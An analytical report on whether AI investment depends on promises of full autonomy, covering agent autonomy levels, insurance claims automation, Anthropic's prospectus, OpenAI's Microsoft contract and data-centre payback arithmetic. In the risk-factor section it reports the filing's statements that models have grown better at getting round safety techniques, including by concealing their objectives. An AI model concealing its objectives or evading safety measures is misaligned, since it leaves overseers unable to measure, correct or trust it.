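# Does investment in large language models depend on promises of full autonomy?

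## What does full autonomy mean, and why does it matter to investors?

In the debate about AI at work, full autonomy means that a system does nearly all the tasks of a job, including unusual cases, and that people use the results without checking them. Investors care about it because employers spend far more on wages than on software. A company whose system can do an accountant's work competes for part of a salary, rather than part of the software budget that pays for the accountant's tools. That prospect has drawn money into firms such as Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

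Both firms build large language models ("models" for short), which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, code or actions in reply to instructions. A model by itself answers a request and stops. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with software tools. It might search a database, read the results, fill in a form and try another route if the form rejects an entry. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the agent's "central engine", to which developers add memory, planning and access to tools. An agent without access to an insurer's payment system, for example, cannot pay a claim, however good its model is.

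An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask permission before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. So when a seller truthfully says that a product "runs autonomously", this may describe only how the product is set up, and an investor still needs to know how often it gets things right.

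The word is also used loosely. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous agent as one that completes tasks without human intervention, but gives the programming assistant GitHub Copilot as an example. Feng and colleagues use "copilot" as a metaphor for the lowest of their five levels, where the user stays in charge throughout, and give Microsoft Copilot as an example. At their highest level, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

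A simpler scale is enough for questions about investment. Its four levels depend on who does the work and whether a person checks the result before anyone relies on it.

### One job at four steps

Insurance claims work is a good test case because it mixes routine paperwork with disputes and site visits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* counts about 376,100 jobs for adjusters, examiners and investigators in 2025. These workers determine whether a policy covers a loss, inspect the damage, interview claimants and witnesses, look for fraud, decide what the insurer should pay and negotiate the settlement. They also help lawyers and expert witnesses defend outcomes that claimants contest.

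In *assisted use*, a person does this work and the model helps. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* describes such a system, which finds relevant policy information for claims staff and handles routine interactions. Despite the headline, the claims professional still handles the claim.

In *supervised delegation*, the model does the task and a person checks the result before it takes effect. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a system the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. It uses seven agents. One plans the work, and another monitors data security. Four others confirm that the policy covers spoiled food, check the claim against weather records, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. The last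 agent summarizes the results for an employee, who makes the payment decision. The agents finish in less than five minutes, and Allianz says the system has cut total processing and settlement time by 80%. The company chose a kind of claim that is easy to handle, with small sums and storms that weather records can confirm.

In *unattended work*, the model does the task and the result goes into use without anyone checking it. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in German pet insurance in 2025. Software reads the invoice, AI models compare details such as the date and policy number with the insurer's records, and the system sends uncertain cases to an employee. Allianz doesn't specify whether these AI models are language models, so the example illustrates unattended work but doesn't measure what language models can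 do.

*Full autonomy* would mean handling the other half of the pet claims and the rest of the adjuster's job, including flooded houses, suspected arson and claimants who hire lawyers. Neither Allianz system attempts this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers use the term, states that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation", though its source for this is from 2025. Changes in how the job is done may make more of it possible to automate. A language model can't walk through a damaged kitchen, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that software can already estimate a claim from photographs, which a claimant can take.

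An insurer can give its AI different levels of autonomy for different tasks, so no single level describes the whole company. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Agentic AI Transforms Insurance Claims in 2026* advises insurers to sort their decisions into those that software may make alone, those that a person must review first, and those where software may only recommend.

A figure like 49.7% overstates how close an insurer is to full autonomy, at least in payroll savings, because the claims that software settles alone tend to be the quick ones. Suppose an easy claim takes an employee ten minutes and a hard one takes forty, and the insurer receives equal numbers of each. Automating every easy claim would remove half the claims but only a fifth of the hours.

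### Software budgets and wage budgets

*Services*, an essay for company founders by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the standard version of the commercial argument. A business might spend $10,000 a year on the bookkeeping program QuickBooks and $120,000 on an accountant to close the books. Sequoia calls a product that helps the accountant a "copilot" and one that closes the books an "autopilot". The autopilot's maker sells finished work rather than a tool, and can set its price against what the customer used to pay for that work.

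The same contrast holds in claims handling. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026) listed a standard subscription at $25 per user per month and a premium one at $125, or $1,500 a year. The median US claims adjuster earned $78,000 in May 2025, 52 times the annual price of a premium seat. If a vendor could replace the adjuster and charged a quarter of the wage, it would collect $19,500 a year, as much as it would cost to buy thirteen premium seats.

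Investors have said openly that they are paying for AI that can replace labour. Sebastian Duesterhoeft, a partner at Lightspeed Venture Partners, told the *Financial Times* that AI "captures labour spend", whereas ordinary business software competes for IT budgets. The Decoder's *Investors believe AI will replace labor costs instead of just software* links this reasoning to a funding round that valued Anthropic at $350 billion.

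Estimates of how much larger the wage budget is than the software budget vary widely. Sequoia puts spending on services at six dollars for every dollar of software. *Service as Software*, from the venture firm Madrona, gives a figure of hundreds of dollars in wages per software dollar, although its totals ($900 billion for business software, tens of trillions for labour) imply a ratio between ten and a hundred. The venture investor Tunguz estimates the ratio by department, with four to one in customer support and as much as 25 to one in engineering. All three invest in start-ups and have an interest in a high estimate. Nobody seriously disputes that the wage budget is larger, but a valuation based on one of these ratios could be off by a factor of ten.

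A worker's wage also limits what a vendor can charge for replacing that worker, but the vendor may have to charge less. Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC told Fortune (2026) that the market for a product like Claude is "essentially the labor market for that work output". He added that cheaper industry-specific models, built on open-source systems, could reduce Anthropic's share of that market. If two vendors can both replace the adjuster, competition will push their prices down towards the cost of running the agents. If a customer still pays somebody to check the work, that pay reduces the saving.

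AI vendors can win some of the money that companies now spend on wages without offering full autonomy. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports typical gains of 10% to 20% per employee among health insurers in the least ambitious of the three approaches it describes, and efficiency gains of 30% to 80% where insurers rebuild whole processes so that agents can run them end to end. Even the smaller gain lets an insurer leave some vacancies unfilled. Sequoia advises founders to begin with tasks that companies already outsource, since replacing a contractor is easier than dismissing staff. A customer who buys finished work this way may not know or care whether the vendor uses people to correct the agents, but the vendor's shareholders should care because they bear the cost.

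### Four finance terms

*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI mainly means data centres and the chips inside them. The buyer pays up front and earns the money back over years, if at all. A company that spends $10 billion on chips that stay useful for five years must earn $2 billion a year from them, after running costs, to recover the purchase price.

*Annualised revenue*, also called run-rate revenue, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's had reached $47 billion in May, or about $3.9 billion of sales in a month. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, on an investor site, gives the figure as $14 billion in February, so it had more than tripled by May. When a company is growing fast, its annualised revenue is far higher than the sales in its accounts. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale showed revenue of $16.3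 billion, about a third of the May figure, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Augment also warns that annualised revenue has no standard accounting definition, and that some companies scale up revenue while others scale up new orders.

The *total addressable market* is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured every sale in a given market. The company chooses how to define that market, so the number can be very large. In an August 2026 article on Anthropic's estimate of $30 trillion for its own market, Fortune recalled that Uber, the ride-hailing firm, claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by counting the value of all travel by private car and public transport worldwide. Sequoia's estimate for claims adjusting is much smaller, at $50 billion to $80 billion for the labour market including outside claims administrators. But a start-up that replaced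 all 376,100 US jobs at the median wage would take in about $29 billion a year, well short of Sequoia's lower figure. Benefits, overheads, contractors' margins and other countries could account for the difference.

A *bubble* is a period in which asset prices are far higher than the assets' later earnings can support. Even a useful technology can be part of a bubble if investors pay too much for it. Because the definition depends on later earnings, nobody can be certain at the time whether a period is a bubble.

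### Three separate claims

Critics who call AI investment a bet on full autonomy usually combine three claims, and different evidence bears on each:

- AI companies promised autonomy to investors. Prospectuses, pitches and executives' public statements can confirm or refute this.
- Today's valuations and spending need autonomy in order to pay off. This is a matter of arithmetic: what the data centres cost, what customers pay now, and how much more they would have to pay.
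- The technology falls short of autonomy. Here the evidence comes from tests of how much work agents finish alone, and from what happens when employers rely on them.

Any one of these can be true without the others. A company may promise full autonomy but not need it, because subscriptions to a good assistant cover the cost of its data centres. The promise would be an exaggeration, but shareholders could still do well. Prices can also depend on autonomy that no company promised. Duesterhoeft introduced the argument about labour spending with "We took a view", which describes an investor's own inference, and investors can bid up a price on an inference while the company stays cautious in its formal filings. Business software ordinarily falls short of full autonomy. Spreadsheets never did an accountant's whole job, but their makers prospered because nobody had paid for them on the assumption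 that they would.

Evidence that models fall short of full autonomy also goes out of date fastest. In 2025 Zou and colleagues called the rush to full autonomy "premature", citing fabricated output, trouble with ambiguous instructions and the lack of anyone legally responsible for an agent's mistakes. Newer models may have considerably weakened the first two objections. But a better model doesn't by itself settle who is legally responsible, so an insurer whose agent handles claims as well as its staff do could still want an employee's name on the decision.

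## What have AI companies promised investors?

AI executives have predicted, sometimes with dates, that models will take over large parts of office work. Their companies are more cautious in documents that investors can sue over. Knowing where each statement appeared and who could hold the company to it helps establish what the company promised.

A chief executive who predicts in an interview that AI agents will replace accountants takes little legal risk. US law forbids fraud in statements to investors, but an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not fraud, and courts usually dismiss vague optimism as sales talk. A company takes more legal risk in its prospectus, the document it must give buyers when it first offers shares to the public. If the prospectus misstates a fact that matters to investors, or misleads them by omitting one, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone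 meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts, but it does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs). Buyers can also sue over false statements in the videos and slides that promote a share sale, though a slogan usually contains little that they can prove false.

### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, two years before it had a commercial product. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. This goal goes beyond full autonomy in one job, since it covers most paid work. But the charter gives no date, and OpenAI wrote it for the public when it had no shareholders.

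When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it warned them that they could lose what they put in. It also advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", saying it was hard to know what role money would play once the company reached its goal of AGI.

AGI then became a contract term. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had a licence that covered only the technology OpenAI developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft would then have had no licence to the technology OpenAI had set out to build. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This test doesn't measure autonomy, since a popular assistant could pass it and a fully autonomous system could fail it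 if competition kept its price low.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote these terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, and OpenAI agreed to keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft, which knew OpenAI's technology better than almost any other investor, used its bargaining power to make sure it would do well whether or not AGI arrived before 2032.

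### Forecasts about workers

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI's terms of use for individual customers, which had taken effect a month earlier, required them to check the model's output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using it. The terms also barred customers from using output about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as insurance decisions.

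The blog post and the terms don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman was writing about future agents and the terms covered a product already on sale. But later products also left people in charge. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told users that the system would request permission before any action with serious consequences. Altman had by then declared his forecast more or less fulfilled, writing in June that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived and giving programming as the example. This was a fair claim, because he had never promised that agents would work without supervision.

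Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made forecasts that are easier to check. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within twelve. In May he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The second forecast runs until 2030. Amodei presented it as a warning and urged governments to prepare, so calling it a sales pitch would be unfair. But investors can also infer from it something about how much a company might one day charge for a product that may replace so many workers.

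Venture investors such as Sequoia made the commercial promise more directly by advising founders to sell finished work instead of software. OpenAI and Anthropic are not responsible for that advice.

### The $30 trillion market

On August 25, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors in its share sale that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion a year. The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, who said Anthropic reached the figure by looking at the full scope of work that AI models could complete (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). The estimate therefore counts human labour, whereas a software company would normally count software spending.

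The analyst Fred Hickey called the estimate absurd because the whole US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). The technology analyst Ben Bajarin argues that Anthropic still has plenty of room to grow, but he uses a smaller benchmark, the amount businesses spend on software (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*).

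| What the figure measures | Trillions of dollars a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US economic output | 32.5 | Nolan |
| Anthropic's market, as reported in August 2026 | over 30 | Dina |
| SpaceX's market, as it told investors before its own listing | 28.5 | Dina |
| Revenue of 191 listed US technology companies in 2025 | 2.4 | Dina |
| Business software spending outside China | almost 1.5 | Fried |
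| Anthropic's reported sales goal for the end of the decade | close to 0.2 | Nolan |

Hickey's comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic sells worldwide and the world economy produces about $120 trillion a year. Labour income is the better measure. The International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive slightly more than half of world output, or a little over $60 trillion, so the $30 trillion would be nearly half of everything people earn from work. To collect it, AI companies would have to charge as much as the workers did, leaving customers no saving.

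Dina notes that Anthropic does not claim it will collect the full $30 trillion, so the estimate commits the company to very little, wherever it appears. Shareholders can complain if sales fall short of a target, but they can hardly show that a company misstated the value of all the work its models might someday do. Anthropic's reported sales goal is less than 1% of the estimate and about 13% of current business software spending, so the company could in principle reach it without drawing on wage budgets.

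### What Anthropic put in its prospectus

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, on June 1. Reuters obtained a copy in September, and the company filed the public version on October 26. On November 10 Anthropic (2026) opened its roadshow, a round of presentations to potential investors, and offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $58 billion to $64 billion.

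Anthropic's S-1 describes some very large ambitions. *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) highlights the filing's vision of a coming "age of miracles", with benefits ranging from shorter queues at the vehicle licensing office to a possible cure for cancer. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) cites the passages on biology as evidence that Anthropic wants investors to expect far more than a tool for writing code and summarising papers.

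Those passages are carefully worded, though. Anthropic "believes" that AI will greatly speed up medicine, "potentially" curing Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. It states as fact that it has begun to make biological discoveries with Claude. Its example is a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". A court could examine whether the discovery took place, but nobody could sue if the molecule never proved useful for gene editing.

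Anthropic's filing claims less about code than Amodei forecast in an interview. In March 2025, he thought AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. Nineteen months later, Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its own code, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Since that share is still growing, people must still write some of the code. The filing doesn't prove Amodei wrong, because he was talking about programming in general. But Anthropic has access to its models before any customer does, so if its own engineers still write some code, engineers at other companies probably write more.

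Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", in which models do the research that produces better models, which then do the next round of research faster. This is the part of the strategy that depends most on autonomy. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The filing describes models that already "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

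If Mowshowitz is right, autonomy matters to Anthropic's shareholders even if no customer ever wants it. The company could sell insurers only assistants and still need highly autonomous agents in its own laboratory to keep those assistants ahead of the competition. Agents without full autonomy would also speed up the work, for example by running experiments overnight for a researcher to check in the morning. The company says it needs to move faster than its rivals, who are trying to do the same.

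### What the risk factors say about autonomy

A prospectus must list the main ways buyers could lose money. In Anthropic's, these risks take up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count. Anthropic warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It says that where models write its code and carry out its research, misaligned behaviour (departures from what the developers intended) could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. It adds that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result".

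In its filing, Anthropic presents autonomy as both its plan and a leading risk. Handing more research to its models may let the company improve them faster, but its staff may also understand less about what the models are doing. Shareholders would bear much of the cost of a disaster. Anthropic warns that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either.

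These warnings concern systems that act outside human control. Businesses that use agents also face a more ordinary problem: agents can make mistakes while under human control. If an agent reads a policy correctly but miscalculates the payment, the insurer loses money or faces an angry claimant. Whether agents can replace adjusters probably depends more on how often they make such mistakes than on any of the dangers described above.

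Nolan recounts that Anthropic would not let the US government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and that the Department of War responded by designating the company a national security risk. Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. Its refusal despite these risks is some evidence that it doesn't talk about the limits of autonomy only for show.

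People disagree about how much weight to give the risk factors. Lawyers have an incentive to list every danger they can think of, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. A warning that the product might be dangerously powerful can also work as an advertisement. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating aligning its models as a mostly routine problem. The filing can't settle this, since it shows what Anthropic chose to disclose and not what its staff believe. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

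The cover also identifies Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose most of the board. If the directors decide that a more autonomous product is too dangerous to release, shareholders who invested because they expected it will have limited grounds for complaint.

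Anthropic's marketing for the sale was milder than the August reports had suggested. The website for the offering opens with the founders' statement that AI "could" speed up science and bring cures within reach "if managed well". The roadshow video has chapters on three customers: the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. The financial highlights begin with $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 11,900 customers who had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year. These claims are about present business and would be just as true if every one of those customers had an employee checking the output.

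### Signed orders at the cloud companies

The companies that build most of the data centres justify the expense differently. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, sell computing capacity to AI developers and ordinary businesses. On their earnings calls in early 2026, executives at all three told investors that customers wanted more capacity than the companies could supply. Microsoft also reported $625 billion of signed commercial contracts that it had not yet fulfilled. These disclosures are fairly solid, and the companies can be held accountable for them. An investor who relies on them does not need to predict when an agent will be able to do an adjuster's job.

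But Microsoft said in the same results that about 45% of the $625 billion came from OpenAI. The remainder, around $350 billion, had grown 28% in a year, which is healthy for a company of that size but much less dramatic. OpenAI's orders are real contracts, but its ability to pay depends on what its own customers will spend in later years. Anthropic is in a similar position, with $637 billion of computing commitments by Fried's figure. Many of its customers pay by usage and have made no commitment beyond the current year, while Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

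Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and also own shares in it. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces that they run. The three companies don't forecast autonomy when they make their case to investors, but some of their orders come from companies whose leaders do, so a Microsoft shareholder may be relying on Altman's optimism without having read his blog.

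### The critics and the cash-flow reply

Critics argue that the promise of autonomy holds the prices up. In a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, the technology journalist Brian Merchant argued that talk of AGI helped OpenAI raise more money than its sales could justify and made software for automating jobs sound like something grander. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had written in August 2023 that the generative AI economy rested more on promise than on commercial use. He doubted that developers would soon stop their models from inventing facts, and thought customers might lose interest.

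Gruber (2026) made the harshest version of this argument after the September leak. In *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, Gruber contends that the offering makes no sense if Anthropic is one strong competitor among several, and that the price is reasonable only to somebody who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to build a superintelligence.

Marcus's point about commercial use is out of date. By late October 2026, nearly 2,000 customers were paying Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and 250 were paying $10 million or more, according to Fried. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, were paying it $100,000 a year. Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses in the third quarter. At that level of spending, they can't have been replacing much of their workforce with Claude, so most were presumably paying for help with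 work their employees still do.

Merchant and Gruber object to the price, so large sales are not a rebuttal. Investors such as Alex Brunicki of Backed VC offer a reply. Brunicki told Nolan that professionals will treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement and build their own models of the cash Anthropic might generate, starting from its current markets, its contracts and the products it plans to release soon. He thought small investors were more likely to take the number at face value, since few of them build spreadsheets. He also expected many AI start-ups with multi-billion-dollar valuations to "go to zero".

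*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus, gives an example of such a spreadsheet. It calculates what a buyer would earn over ten years at a reported price of $2 trillion for the whole company, assuming that revenue after next year grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years. If the slowdown of the third quarter of 2026 continues, next year's revenue is about $82 billion and the buyer earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond. If revenue instead grows at the slowest of eight rates measured from the filing, it reaches $193 billion next year and the buyer earns between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. The calculation uses neither the $30 trillion figure nor any assumption about autonomy.

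Alphabet's sales rose about fivefold between 2013 and 2023. If Anthropic's sales rose fivefold from $193 billion, they would reach roughly $1 trillion a year, about two-thirds of what businesses outside China now spend on all software. Software budgets will also grow over the decade, and Anthropic may find revenue elsewhere, such as in drug development. But it would have to share those budgets with OpenAI, Google and every existing software company. One supplier seems unlikely to reach $1 trillion without taking a good deal of the money now spent on wages, so an investor who counts on the higher return is probably also betting that AI will replace labour.

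## Can the spending pay off if models remain assistants?

Models that remain assistants, whether in assisted use or supervised delegation, could probably pay for the data centres that the largest technology companies are building in 2026. Several more years of building at $1 trillion a year would be much harder to justify, because the models would have to save roughly two-fifths of the cost of the world's office work. Both conclusions depend heavily on how long the chips stay useful and how much of the saving the sellers can keep.

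### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their capital expenditure for 2026 to total between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to a tally of their October results in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Three of the four have raised their forecasts since January, and Microsoft's is well above Fitzgerald's January estimate.

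| Capital expenditure for 2026, billions of dollars | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |

The companies have not given investors spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reported that by July some Wall Street forecasters had already predicted that total.

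These totals are only a rough measure of the bet on language models. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion total in the third quarter, with the rest going to retail and other businesses. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so its data centres could pay off through better-targeted adverts even if agents never did anyone's job. But other companies are building too. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate from the data firm FactSet that put spending by the large cloud companies near $800 billion for 2026, though that figure also counted finance leases and customer prepayments.

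The four companies have little spare cash to pay for further increases in spending. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027, the extra $270 billion or so will have to come from higher sales, savings or lenders.

### How much revenue the data centres need

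Suppose a company spends K dollars on data centres that stay useful for L years. It must earn back K/L each year to recover the purchase price. Its investors also want a yearly return r on their capital, which adds rK. Both amounts have to come out of whatever revenue remains after electricity, staff and other running costs. If that remainder is a share m of the yearly revenue R, then mR = K/L + rK, which rearranges to:

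R = K(1/L + r) / m

If data centres that cost $1 trillion last five years, their owner needs $200 billion a year to recover the cost. A required return of 10% a year adds $100 billion. At a margin of 60% before depreciation, the owner needs $500 billion of annual revenue to have that $300 billion left after running costs, or 50 cents a year for every dollar spent.

Bringing in $500 billion a year would take about 208 million subscriptions at $200 a month, more than one for each of the roughly 160 million people who have jobs in the United States. At $25 a month, the price OpenAI listed in August for a standard business seat, it would take 1.7 billion. If the sellers instead replaced workers and collected a fifth of each wage, they would have to replace workers who earn a total of $2.5 trillion a year, which is 32 million people at the median pay of a US claims adjuster.

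Changing the asset life or the margin moves the answer a long way. The table keeps the $1 trillion cost and the 10% return.

| Useful life | Margin of 50% | Margin of 60% | Margin of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $867 billion | $722 billion | $619 billion |
| 5 years | $600 billion | $500 billion | $429 billion |
| 6 years | $533 billion | $444 billion | $381 billion |
| 10 years | $400 billion | $333 billion | $286 billion |

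Five years may be too short a life to assume for a whole data centre. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years in its accounts. The other 35% went on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, $1 trillion spent in these proportions needs only $376 billion of yearly revenue. But an accounting life is an estimate, and a six-year-old chip may still work but earn very little because newer chips can run the same model more cheaply. If Alphabet's servers stopped earning after three years, the yearly revenue needed would rise to $557 billion.

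The formula applies the full return to the original price every year, although the owner has already recovered part of that price by the second year. Treating the purchase like a loan repaid in equal instalments lowers the $500 billion to about $440 billion. The formula also leaves out taxes and the months when a half-built data centre earns nothing, both of which would raise the requirement.

Customers must spend more when a developer such as Anthropic rents its computing, because they have to cover the developer's staff and other costs as well as the rent. Damodaran (2026) estimates in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that computing took 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, customers would have to spend about $1.04 trillion for $500 billion to reach the owners of the data centres. The gap should narrow as developers grow, since their other costs need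 not rise as fast as sales. It is also smaller when a company like Google sells its own models from its own data centres.

Under the standard assumptions, spending $730 billion, the middle of the 2026 forecasts, requires $365 billion a year in revenue. The next year's data centres would need additional revenue. If the companies spent $1 trillion a year for five years, all the equipment would be running at once and would need $2.5 trillion a year. Businesses outside China now spend almost $1.5 trillion on software, so the sellers would have to draw on other budgets even if AI replaced every other program.

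### What AI sales bring in so far

The detailed accounts in Anthropic's prospectus are the best evidence of what customers pay for language models. The company reported revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and exceeded that in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The amended prospectus of November 2 added third-quarter accounts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The quarterly accounts are unaudited, and the first-quarter figures here are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

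| Anthropic in 2026, billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.731 | −1.667 |
| Second quarter | 11.555 | +0.974 |
| Third quarter | 16.956 | −0.567 |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's own adjusted figure, which also excludes pay in shares, shows a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Shareholders have reason to be wary of the adjusted figure, since paying staff in shares reduces everyone else's stake in the company.

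The same accounts show a much larger net loss for Anthropic of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, but almost all of it was a charge that an accounting rule required as the company's convertible notes rose in value. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion.

Anthropic's computing costs fell from more than two and a half times its revenue to 48% of its revenue over the period that Damodaran charts, an encouraging trend for anyone who thinks assistants can be a good business. Customers presumably still check most of what they buy from Anthropic, so the company reached an operating profit, at least for one quarter, without full autonomy.

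Revenue growth slowed, though, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue compared with the quarter before. Damodaran also notes that five customers account for a quarter of the company's sales.

Anthropic put its annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that this was roughly 14% more than a month earlier. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees, so a single busy month raises the figure a lot. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a steadier figure of $68 billion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth in the annualised figure will slow, possibly sharply.

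Anthropic's $68 billion looks small next to the $365 billion that the 2026 data centres need, and only about half of it goes on computing. But Anthropic is one customer among many, and most of the equipment companies bought in 2026 has hardly begun to bring in revenue, so it is fairer to compare this year's growth in sales with last year's construction.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes enough figures to apply this test. Its capital expenditure doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so a year earlier it was spending roughly $100 billion a year. At 50 cents of revenue per dollar, that spending had to bring in about $51 billion of new yearly sales. AWS's quarterly revenue grew 39% over the year to $46.0 billion, which works out to an extra $52 billion a year. By this rough test, last year's construction is paying off.

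The match is partly a coincidence, because some of AWS's spending replaced worn-out equipment and some of its growth came from computing unrelated to AI. Amazon doesn't disclose how much of AWS's growth came from Anthropic. Ehsan points out that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic returns to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to know how much demand would exist without the investment.

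The coming year is a harder test. AWS is now spending at a pace of $204 billion a year, which at the same ratio requires $102 billion of new sales if the equipment lasts five years. Amazon's management believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, and 40% growth would add about $74 billion to its present annualised revenue. That is well short of $102 billion, but it would almost be enough with the mix of asset lives that Alphabet reports, under which AWS would need about $77 billion.

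### What earlier estimates assumed

Analysts have published such calculations since 2023. Their answers differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about how long the equipment lasts and what share of work AI can do.

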